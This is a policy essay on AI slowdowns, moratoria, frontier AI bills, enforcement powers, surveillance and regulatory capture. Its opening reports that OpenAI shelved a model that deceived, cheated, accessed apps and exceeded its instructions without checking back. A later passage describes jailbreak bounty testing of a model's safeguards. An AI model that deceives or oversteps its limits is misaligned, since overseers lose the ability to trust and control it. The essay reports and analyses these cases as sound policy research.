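OpenAI withheld a model for a different reason in September. GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release in October, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model also went beyond what people had asked it to do and did not check back for directions.

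Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly because of what users might do with it, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of what the model did. Some outsiders could use Mythos and report on it, but when a company cancels a release, customers, rivals and most public institutions have nothing to examine. OpenAI confirmed its decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

A deceptive model is also unreliable for anyone trying to use it to seize power, so GPT-6.1 may have given OpenAI less of an advantage than an equally capable, obedient model would have. But researchers can still get useful work from a flawed model if they supervise it closely, and cancelling its release doesn't stop them. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as for users. A rule that protected checks on power would turn that aim into a limit on internal use that outsiders could verify.

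The delay was fairly short in the end. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Broad access and the cost of misuse

Broad release makes it harder for a small group to have sole use of a powerful model. Forethought thinks such sole use is one of the conditions that could make a coup possible. Broad release also helps defenders. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, but Glasswing had about 200 partners in June. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that governments and companies are putting resources into restricting access while underfunding work that would make society more resilient to attacks.

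The main drawback is that attackers also get the model. They need only one unrepaired flaw, and flaws take longer to repair than to find. Attacks can also damage checks on power directly, for example by disabling a court's records system or giving a government an excuse to claim emergency powers.

The danger is probably greater in biology because a software update can't undo the release of a virus. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models without specific training for the task. The same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering most biology and chemistry questions. It planned to let selected researchers use the model without that restriction.

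Releasing a model with safeguards is a reasonable compromise for most uses. Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, although they sometimes caught harmless requests. Testers in an outside bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards across a wide range of requests. The British institute had made progress towards one during a short test, and Anthropic expects somebody to find one eventually. The safeguards therefore give defenders extra time, but how much is hard to predict.

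Anthropic also keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to help catch attacks. It logs when staff look at the data and doesn't use it for training. Even so, a journalist investigating Anthropic might prefer a model that the company can't monitor.

If a model's weights were open, no company or government could cut off a critic's access to it. But users could also remove the safeguards, and nobody could recall the model after an attack. Open weights wouldn't make everyone equally powerful either, since the big companies would still have far more chips.

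A developer could wait to publish the weights until defenders had repaired the worst flaws and other companies had similar models. If Anthropic's estimate is right, that might take six to 12 months. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a year-old model is about a tenth as capable as the newest one, so publishing late would give people an independent tool without letting them catch up with insiders.

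## Whether institutions use the time they are given

Extra time protects checks on power only if legislators, regulators, judges and voters use it. Earlier moratoria on risky technologies give some idea of when they do. AI is a more recent test, since all these institutions had good reason to act in 2026.

### Four past moratoria

| Moratorium | Who imposed it | Decisions made meanwhile | How it ended |
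|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, July 1974 to February 1975 | Leading biologists, voluntarily | Scientists agreed on safety precautions | Work resumed, and federal guidelines followed in June 1976 |
| Gain-of-function research (making certain viruses more dangerous in order to study them), October 2014 to December 2017 | The White House, by withholding new federal funding | Advisers weighed risks and benefits, and officials designed a review process | Funding resumed, subject to review |
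| Germany's seven oldest nuclear reactors, March to June 2011 | Chancellor Angela Merkel's government | Two expert commissions reported, and parliament voted to close every reactor | It became a phase-out, and the last reactors closed in April 2023 |
| Nuclear weapons tests, November 1958 to September 1961 | The US, the Soviet Union and Britain | None, because talks stalled over inspections | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

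*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* uses cases like these to argue that moratoria are either lifted quickly or turned into lasting bans. For checks on power, what people did during each moratorium matters more.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and took four days to settle most of the questions about which DNA experiments could restart and under what precautions. Their field was small, and many of them depended on federal grants. Elected bodies took longer. Congress considered several bills on the research in 1977 and passed none. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did better. In July 1976 it halted the riskier experiments in the city for three months, later extended the halt, and asked a panel of residents to study the matter. The panel recommended letting the work proceed under rules somewhat stricter than the federal ones, and the council adopted them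 in early 1977.

The gain-of-function pause took 38 months to produce a review process that has since covered only a handful of projects. It also applied only to federally funded research. The same limit would seriously weaken a pause on AI development, because private investors fund most of the work.

Germany moved fastest after the Fukushima accident. Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on 14 March 2011, three days after the accident began. Two weeks later, voters in the state of Baden-Württemberg ended almost six decades of rule by her party. By the end of June, parliament had voted 513 to 79 for a complete phase-out. Politicians could decide this quickly because they had argued about nuclear power for decades and an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002.

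German courts were much slower than parliament. In February 2013, a court in Hesse ruled that officials had acted unlawfully when they shut the Biblis nuclear plant for the moratorium, partly because they had not given its owner a hearing. By then parliament had closed the plant permanently, so the ruling couldn't reopen it.

These three moratoria dealt with hazards, and the people they restrained could not realistically defy the institutions restraining them. The biologists mostly agreed with the aim, and the German utilities were rich but had to obey the law. A slowdown meant to restrain a head of state, or a company whose AI the army relies on, would face much stronger resistance.

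The nuclear test moratorium is closer to that situation. Negotiators spent 34 months disagreeing about how to verify a permanent ban, while the Soviet Union secretly prepared to start testing again. Within two months of resuming, it exploded the largest bomb in history. The 1963 treaty, which allowed underground tests, came two years after the moratorium collapsed and followed the scare of the Cuban missile crisis. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* counts this as a moratorium that later became law, which is true but makes the process look smoother than it was.

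Four famous cases can't show how often institutions waste a delay, but they suggest that time is most useful when a particular group has a particular decision to make and can ensure it is followed. Asilomar and the German commissions met those conditions. The Geneva test-ban talks had a clear subject, but no one there could impose a decision.

### Congress since 2023

Congress's record since the 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause suggests what it might have done with one. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI that autumn. Hickok and Rotenberg complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while the press and public could not listen. The forums led to a report in May 2024, 14 months after the open letter, which emphasized funding and had little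 on safeguards. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI and personal data all stalled.

Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed to this, because few outsiders understood the proposals or the need to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. A six-month pause would not have solved either problem.

Legislators moved faster in 2026, mostly in reaction to events. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Lori Trahan decided to support a joint bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. They turned a discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks and introduced it on 23 July, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. The bill then went to committee. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor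 by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation.

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
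|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before any release | Binding standards, and power to block release |
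| Limits on the speed of progress | No direct provision | No direct provision | The regulator can limit growth in capabilities or in inputs such as compute |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would let officials require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. So far it has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none.

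Bills that the current Congress has not passed lapse on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, most of it would not take effect until the Act's 18-month waiting period ended on 1 January 2029, after the next presidential election.

The power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately, so for about a year and a half, a member of the president's cabinet could halt an AI model while most of the ordinary testing rules were still being written. The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how to make such a power safer. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

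These bills are mainly about dangerous models. They deal much less with what an owner or a president may do with a model that passes every test, so they would help more against cyberattacks or loss of control than against a coup. The SAFE draft's limits on the speed of progress are the main exception, because they would give other institutions more time whatever the danger.

Congress can also investigate people without passing a law. In early December, both chambers questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about whether the company's chips had reached China through another firm. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before a Senate committee on 17 December. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many more inquiries that Democrats plan once they gain the power to subpoena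 witnesses in January. The incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised to examine both Nvidia and alleged abuse of power at the Commerce Department.

The Nvidia inquiry is probably the congressional action on AI that bears most directly on concentrated power, because it concerns how a dominant company deals with the officials who regulate it. It also raises the awkward question of whether the department Congress is investigating should house the new AI regulator, as all three bills propose.

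### The states and the European Union

American states have done more than Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes state disclosure laws for frontier developers, including California's SB 53 and laws in New York and Illinois. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, so one more legislative session was enough to reach a compromise. State legislators could act partly because the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. These laws give courts, journalists and other legislators information they can use, though they don't take power away from anyone.

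The European Union has postponed some of its AI rules. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and gave companies two years to prepare for duties on high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, policing, border control and courts. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the duties had been due to apply.

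Officials justified the delay mainly by pointing out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The standards bodies had not finished them in two years, and nothing required AI developers to wait. Some of the postponed rules limit how governments use AI against individuals, so the delay weakens a check on state power as well as protection for job applicants and borrowers. The amendment did not postpone the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models.

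The same amendment banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people, and the ban started to apply on 2 December, about four months later. A clear harm with obvious victims and few defenders is much easier to legislate against than a gradual loss of control over powerful institutions.

### Regulators, courts and competitors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted without waiting for a new law. In October, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency was seeking documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry that had begun over the summer. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) then reported that the agency wanted testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

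The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can sue a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't use. It has no general mandate to stop a company from gaining too much political power, though executives who testify under oath might reveal something useful. The inquiry is a weaker check on the president, who dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in 2025.

Officials may also use old powers against AI developers without due process and on doubtful legal grounds, even though those powers were not designed for frontier AI. LawAI argues that this is a serious problem and wants Congress to fix it as soon as possible. The Biblis case shows that a court may agree with the company, but only after the decision has had its effect.

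Courts have been slow to act on market power. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law, and ordered remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the case began. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime, and the judge took competition from AI into account when he decided against breaking up Google. He also barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini AI app. A court can therefore adapt a remedy to new technology, but AI went from a research subject to a mass product while this case was under way.

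A copyright case against Anthropic moved faster. Authors sued in August 2024 over the company's use of pirated books, and within about 13 months it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The settlement compensates people for a specific harm but leaves Anthropic's position in AI more or less unchanged.

Competition moved faster than any of these institutions. Four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI concluded that its own GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Congress took almost that long just to introduce the FRONTIER Act. But competition between two companies with similar incentives doesn't stop either from misusing its models, and it gives both a reason to go faster. It also does little to restrain a government that can buy from whichever company is less strict about how its models are used.

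### Voters

In November 2026, American voters backed restrictions on data centres in 46 of 47 local ballot measures, according to Hickok and Rotenberg. They also cite an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, and 76% opposed a new data centre in their community.

The ballots show that many people will use a vote on AI if they get one. But they were voting on a nearby building, often because of electricity bills and water. A town that refuses a data centre usually sends the developer to another town, and does not change who controls the models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls hostility to data centres largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety. That may be too dismissive, since some opponents also object to the power of technology companies. But a local ballot gives them no direct way to act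 on that objection.

The congressional elections may matter more for concentrated power. Democrats won both chambers, which will let them investigate a Republican administration. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, has already written to the two candidates for majority leader that the Senate is acting too slowly on AI, and named concentrated wealth among the dangers (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, one of the candidates, replied that the American people should decide how AI is developed, rather than "a small handful of tech leaders". He wants the Senate to consider several bills, including the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop the largest online platforms from favouring their own products. Unlike the three frontier AI bills, it directly targets market power.

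Hashim and colleagues mention a poll, commissioned for their newsletter, in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. The next president could take office in January 2029 at the earliest.

### How delay can help incumbents

The people a slowdown is meant to restrain can use the extra time too. A few companies with billions of dollars at stake can organize more easily than millions of voters who would each lose a little. For example, a 2002 law gave German utilities about 20 years to close their nuclear reactors. They kept lobbying, and in 2010 a friendlier government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Without the Fukushima disaster, the original phase-out might well have failed.

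In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act. They didn't get everything they wanted, and officials had an independent reason to postpone the rules because standards were missing. But the long gap between passing the law and applying it gave companies another chance to contest it.

American AI companies are lobbying for rules as well as against them. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus* reports that OpenAI emailed congressional offices in September, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might even make stopping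 the release of a dangerous model legally harder, and that Congress could pass it and then lose interest in anything stronger.

Hashim's objection shows why legislators shouldn't aim for speed alone, since incumbents may prefer a quick, weak law to a slow, strong one. In a September letter coordinated with other groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked senators to ensure that the government, not the companies, sets binding standards. A law's details can also help newcomers. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft behind the FRONTIER Act covered only frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, which would have spared smaller ones the cost of complying.

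A slowdown could also remove the pressure that makes legislators act. Mythos prompted Trahan to negotiate, and Fukushima prompted Merkel to reverse her policy. If slower progress meant fewer frightening incidents, Congress might spend the extra time on other matters while companies signed long contracts with ministries and armies. Schiff (2026), the MONITOR Act's sponsor, admits in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed to regulate social media over the past decade, although it had enough time to do so.

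However, companies lobby and sign contracts whether AI progress is fast or slow, and without a slowdown they would have far more capable systems to help them. The case against delay is therefore strongest when a slowdown is long and has no agenda, because incumbents then keep their advantages and nobody else has to decide anything.

### Making extra time productive

Deadlines help if missing them has consequences. In 1984, Congress told the US Environmental Protection Agency to write rules in stages for the disposal of hazardous waste, and banned putting the waste in the ground if the agency missed its deadlines. Companies that would normally have fought the rules now needed the agency to finish them. The agency issued the last set in May 1990, just as the final deadline arrived.

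A slowdown could work the same way. If a limit on new models stayed in place until auditors had legal access to every frontier developer, the leading companies would want a law granting that access passed quickly. When the EU's standards were late, by contrast, the EU postponed the rules and the companies carried on. But people who oppose AI would have a reason to stall the law, which could prolong the limit indefinitely. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring a vote on a fixed date.

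The White House has also set a deadline. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force, a body working on superintelligence, wants frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, three months after the companies signed the voluntary accord. That is quick for a government, but it is unclear what happens to a company that misses the date.

Legislators can do much of their work before a slowdown starts. Amodei writes that safety advocates spent years supporting measures that would "tee up a fast reaction in the future", such as transparency laws. A statute could go further by including rules that take effect automatically when a model passes a stated test, so Congress would not have to debate them during a crisis. Parts of the SAFE AI Act could also take effect well before 18 months. California already requires the largest developers to report serious incidents, so arranging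 for them to send the same reports to a federal office should not take a year and a half.

Public bodies also need staff who can use the time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that the federal testing centre has the people and tools to keep up with each release. It adds that because there are about five frontier labs, the government could run the tests itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Hickenlooper wants a Senate committee devoted to AI, and Van Hollen wants a joint committee of both chambers. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so either committee would need to rebuild some of the expertise that office provided.

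AI tools could shorten the slowest routine work. Before an American agency issues a major rule, it normally has to invite public comments, which can number in the tens of thousands, and answer the important ones. A model could group the comments and draft replies within days. It could also compare a developer's safety reports with its incident records and list any contradictions. Officials would still have to check the results and make the decisions, and a court could strike down a rule if they hadn't really considered the objections. An agency should avoid depending on a model from the company it is regulating. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers, or give the same task to models from rival companies and look into any differences.

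## The risk that the enforcer becomes too powerful

A slowdown that binds unwilling developers needs an enforcer, a body or state that decides when the limits apply, checks whether developers obey them, and punishes those who don't. An enforcer that abused these powers could cause the kind of power concentration that a slowdown is supposed to prevent. The size of this danger depends on which powers the enforcer has and whether the same people hold all of them.

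### Five powers

| Power | Proper use | Possible abuse | Who could hold it separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see | Inspecting data centres, tracking chips, reading usage logs | Stealing trade secrets, spying on journalists or the opposition | Technical inspectors who can't issue orders |
| To forbid | Stopping a dangerous model | Shutting down a company that officials dislike | A regulator whose orders a court can overturn |
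| To permit | Approving the next model | Favouring friends, demanding concessions | A commission with published criteria and deadlines |
| To punish | Fines, loss of a licence, switching off chips | Ruining an opponent over a minor fault | Courts |
| To develop AI | Research on safety and defence | Keeping for itself what it denies to others | Competing developers, all under the same limits |

The power to permit is probably the easiest to abuse quietly, because an official who has to approve every model can hurt a company just by not answering its application. A company can publicize a ban and challenge it in court. If two developers start with equal capability and capability doubles every 3.6 months, the one that waits 3.6 months longer for approval ends up half as capable as the other.

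AI also lets a government monitor developers with far fewer people. Reading every developer's logs and messages would once have taken thousands of inspectors, any of whom could have told a newspaper about an abuse. If AI did the reading, a few dozen loyal people might be enough.

Combining powers makes them more dangerous. An enforcer that could inspect every developer's methods and also build its own AI could collect the best ideas from all of them and forbid anyone else to do the same. In the earlier example, a developer exempt from a slowdown had a model 11 times as capable as anyone else's after 18 months. An enforcer with its own laboratory could be that exempt developer, and it would also employ the inspectors responsible for detecting such a lead. The most important separation therefore seems to be between AI development and the other four powers.

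### Carlsmith's argument about centralization

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, examines when restraint would bring these powers together. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A developer that slows down alone doesn't need an enforcer. The pressure to centralize comes mainly from having to make several developers slow down together.
2. Within a country, the government can tell developers when to stop and go without building any AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't make them, and its existence doesn't mean that only one company may make them.
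3. Each developer can give a government reviewer a safety case, which is a detailed argument that its next step is safe. The reviewer takes no part in the AI race, so developers can keep their secrets from one another and continue to compete.
4. Rival states have no neutral third party to do this job.
5. An international system would have to overcome enormous commercial and military incentives, so it would probably be more intrusive than existing arms control.
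6. International restraint therefore tends toward a joint project in which countries pool their AI work, or toward one dominant state that imposes limits on the rest.

The aviation comparison shows that a regulator doesn't need to develop AI itself, but it makes the power to forbid look safer than it is. Carlsmith accepts that this power can be worrying in itself, but replies that governments already have it over many technologies. However, a government gains little political power by grounding an airline, whereas one that decides who may use the best AI can deny its opponents the tools it uses to campaign, write laws and search for weaknesses in computer systems.

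The last step is a tendency that a treaty could avoid. If every country stopped developing stronger models, as MIRI's proposed agreement would require at first, none would need to join a common project. The pressure to centralize gets much stronger when countries want to resume development safely, because someone then has to decide which models may go ahead.

### Approving models without leaking secrets

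Suppose an American company wants to train a stronger model and needs approval from an international panel that includes Chinese reviewers. Its safety case would probably describe its training methods in detail. American officials would expect those methods to reach Beijing, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about their own companies' secrets. Carlsmith points out that leaks would also help any illegal project running on hidden chips, which would shorten the time a pause could safely last.

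On the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months, so a hidden project with 10% of the leader's compute would need about 27 months to catch up with a frozen frontier. If reviewing a single model leaked a method that cut the necessary compute by three quarters, the project could catch up 16 months sooner, and the pause would provide less than half of the time it was supposed to.

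National reviewers can leak secrets too, but their government can prosecute them or stop them from taking a job with a competitor. An international body has much less control over a reviewer who goes home to a government that wanted the leak.

Countries could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage, and hidden projects would also benefit. They could also refuse to approve anything, but that would leave no orderly way to end the pause. Carlsmith suggests that AI might help with verification. For example, a model could study the secret material inside a sealed computer and report only whether the safety case was sound. Both countries would have to trust that nobody had given the model a secret loyalty.

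### How strong an international enforcer has to be

If countries have their own reasons to comply, they need less enforcement. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% chance of human extinction. The chance is 60% if its rival builds it first and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush will want to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so the country may be better off holding back even if nobody would punish a violation.

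Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating as long as it expects the other to cooperate. Such an agreement would mainly need inspectors to reassure each side that the other is cooperating, and the inspectors would need little power to punish.

This works less well when the aim is to prevent power concentration. In the example, the risk of extinction discourages each country from rushing. A leader who wanted to dominate the world and was confident of controlling superintelligence would rush whatever the rival did. Restraining that leader would take a stronger enforcer than preventing accidents between cautious governments would, and a stronger enforcer is more dangerous if the wrong person takes charge of it.

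### Whether a long pause would lead to tyranny

Some opponents of a global pause argue that any institution able to enforce it everywhere could become a permanent global tyranny. Without such enforcement, they say, AI development would continue in the countries that ignore the pause.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* explains why enforcement might have to keep getting stricter. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if an international ban made hardware 11 times as expensive, falling prices could cancel the increase in about a decade. More and more people could then afford to train advanced AI, and any country that broke the agreement might become immensely rich. The essay concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, and that creating a world government might require war against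 countries that refused to join.

The essay illustrates this risk with a scenario by Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. The essay also warns that the social effects could outlast the pause. Decades after reunification, people in the former East Germany still vote differently from people in the west.

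The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays about how AI could remove states' and companies' incentives to invest in ordinary people, raises the same concern about much shorter restrictions. It argues that locking down AI laboratories, pausing development, or centralizing it puts a dramatic amount of power into a few hands. It cites, for example, a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI for a global body that could decide when anyone may train a model with more than a billion parameters, even if individual countries objected. GPT-2, a model from 2019, exceeds that limit.

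The essays compare such plans to the Marxist-Leninist promise that a temporary dictatorship would wither away, but Stalin inherited a powerful state that had no incentive to disappear. The essays also predict that a disaster involving AI would make people much more willing to accept emergency powers. They recommend building defences in advance, such as better vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, and more secure software, so that governments have less reason to centralize power.

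This is good advice with or without a slowdown, but defences take time to build, and a slowdown could provide that time. Some of the recommended defences also involve surveillance. The essays call for governments to make DNA suppliers check who their customers are, and they support tracking purchases of dangerous biological materials. Both measures are narrow surveillance of a dangerous product, which is how supporters of chip regulation describe their own proposals.

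The risk also depends heavily on how long a pause lasts. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* leaves open whether a brief pause would be good and argues mainly against restrictions that last for decades. In the discussion below the essay, a critic replied that people and governments would almost certainly abandon a pause before accepting totalitarianism. The author answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. A democracy might well abandon a pause that required everyone to wear a camera around their neck, but an authoritarian government might welcome the pause as an excuse for that surveillance.

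AI could also help create a tyranny if nobody slowed it down. Carlsmith notes that ordinary AI development can concentrate power in companies and governments, and that extra time might help countries preserve checks and balances. The fair comparison is therefore between the enforcer's power and the power that someone else might gain without one. For a pause of a few years that targets large data centres, the enforcer seems like the smaller danger, provided that it doesn't develop AI itself. The longer the pause lasts, the greater the danger from the enforcer becomes by comparison.

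### Chip regulation and mass surveillance

Many of the largest fears about enforcement concern surveillance. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the chip rules in the AI Futures Project's plan against this criticism. The rules would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register with the government and let inspectors in.

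Alexander compares the rules to American controls on potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies that handle these drugs also have to register, accept inspections and prevent theft. The controls cause a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages, but they haven't created a police state. Alexander expects the chip industry, which is now about average among American industries for annoying regulation, to move to the 95th percentile.

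Most people would never deal with the rules directly. An H100 chip costs about $40,000, and ordinary phones and laptops contain nothing as powerful. By the plan's estimate, somebody would have to link 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world to train one frontier model, which would be hard to do in secret. If consumer hardware became much more plentiful, governments might have to tax it or have manufacturers redesign the chips.

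Some of the surveillance already exists. Alexander points to rules from January 2026, when the Trump administration was preparing to let companies sell certain chips to China. The rules require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and to show that those customers check their own customers. Banks also keep records of what people buy, and OpenAI staff sometimes discuss whether to report a user's conversations to the police.

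The drug comparison is a good answer to the claim that chip regulation would mean watching everybody. It is less reassuring about the regulator's power to punish, because a pharmacy inspector can't close every pharmacy in the country at once. Under the plan, chips would eventually contain software that lets either the US or China stop them at any time. If hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties relied on AI running on those chips, an official with access to that software could threaten to shut off their AI without spying on anyone.

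Alexander also admits that a less idealistic government could adopt only the parts of the plan that concentrate power. For example, it could ban new open-weight models but not require companies to publish their research. A legislature could reduce this risk by putting both rules in one law and making the ban lapse if the publication requirement ended.

### What policing research would add

Inspectors can find a large data centre by its power supply, but a new training method may exist only in someone's notes. Peter Barnett's study suggests that testing one may take very few chips. To prevent people from developing such methods, an enforcer would have to watch researchers as well as chips. It might read their messages, search their computers, restrict what they could publish, and question them about conversations with colleagues.

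*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that enforcing such a pause would mean policing what people ordinarily consider free speech. Enforcers would need to understand AI research well enough to recognize a dangerous idea, so they would learn the methods they were suppressing. A government could use the same system against mathematicians who criticized the government, since much of mathematics is relevant to AI.

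Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcing research limits within one country. Governments already prohibit some work on biological and chemical weapons, and a serious threat of punishment deters most people even if the police can't find every violation. It is much harder to verify that a foreign government has stopped its secret research. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned it. Carlsmith writes that the surveillance needed to rule out such projects "quickly becomes extremely scary".

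An enforcer may not need power over research for a short slowdown. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute alone, if they tightened the limits as methods improved. A pause of several decades would be much harder to maintain without policing research. This is a strong reason to prefer a slowdown of a few years, and to avoid giving an enforcer authority over research just because it might need that authority later.

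### Capture by the companies it regulates

An enforcer can also become dangerous by serving the leading companies, which economists call regulatory capture. The companies help write rules they can easily follow, supply most of the experts, and hire officials who hope for a better-paid job.

Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that the company already uses. Karpf also criticizes having evaluators work inside AI companies. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who earned a fifth as much as the employees around them would probably apply to join them eventually. If the evaluators earned similar salaries, the money might come from people who had invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares this arrangement to the energy company Enron and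 its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

Amodei's November plan would answer part of this objection by giving the evaluators legal backing, but the difference in pay would remain. A government could charge all frontier developers a fee, use the money to pay evaluators well, and bar them for two or three years from joining a company they had examined. It could also rotate them between companies, although each evaluator would then know more than one company's secrets.

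David Sacks makes a similar accusation from the opposite political side. In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group, quotes a later complaint that Anthropic wants a "permissioning regime" that would make companies ask Washington before releasing models or selling chips.

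Karpf and Sacks want different remedies. Karpf mentions former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's suggestion that the agency could be much more aggressive with AI companies, while Sacks thinks requiring permission is too heavy-handed. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, is closer to Karpf, arguing that the government should regulate AI but shouldn't let Anthropic and OpenAI design the regulation.

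Replying to the charge of capture in August, Amodei said that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage (Fortune, 2026). Whether a rule disadvantages frontier companies is a reasonable test for any proposal. A waiting period for frontier models burdens the leaders most, while an expensive licence for everyone is hardest on start-ups.

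A disagreement over compute thresholds shows how hard the test can be to apply. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to a draft bill that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That is plausible, because a fixed threshold exempts fewer companies as training compute grows.

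Raising the threshold each year would spare start-ups, but it could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, because better methods make dangerous abilities cheaper to produce. Legislators could instead keep the threshold fixed and give small companies free testing and help with paperwork. Incumbents would then gain less from the rule, and inspectors would still examine models above the threshold.

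If Anthropic is trying to capture its regulator, it has made little progress. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that people outside the company responded coolly to Amodei's proposals. The risk of capture would increase once a regulator existed and needed the companies' data, computers and staff to do its job.

### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

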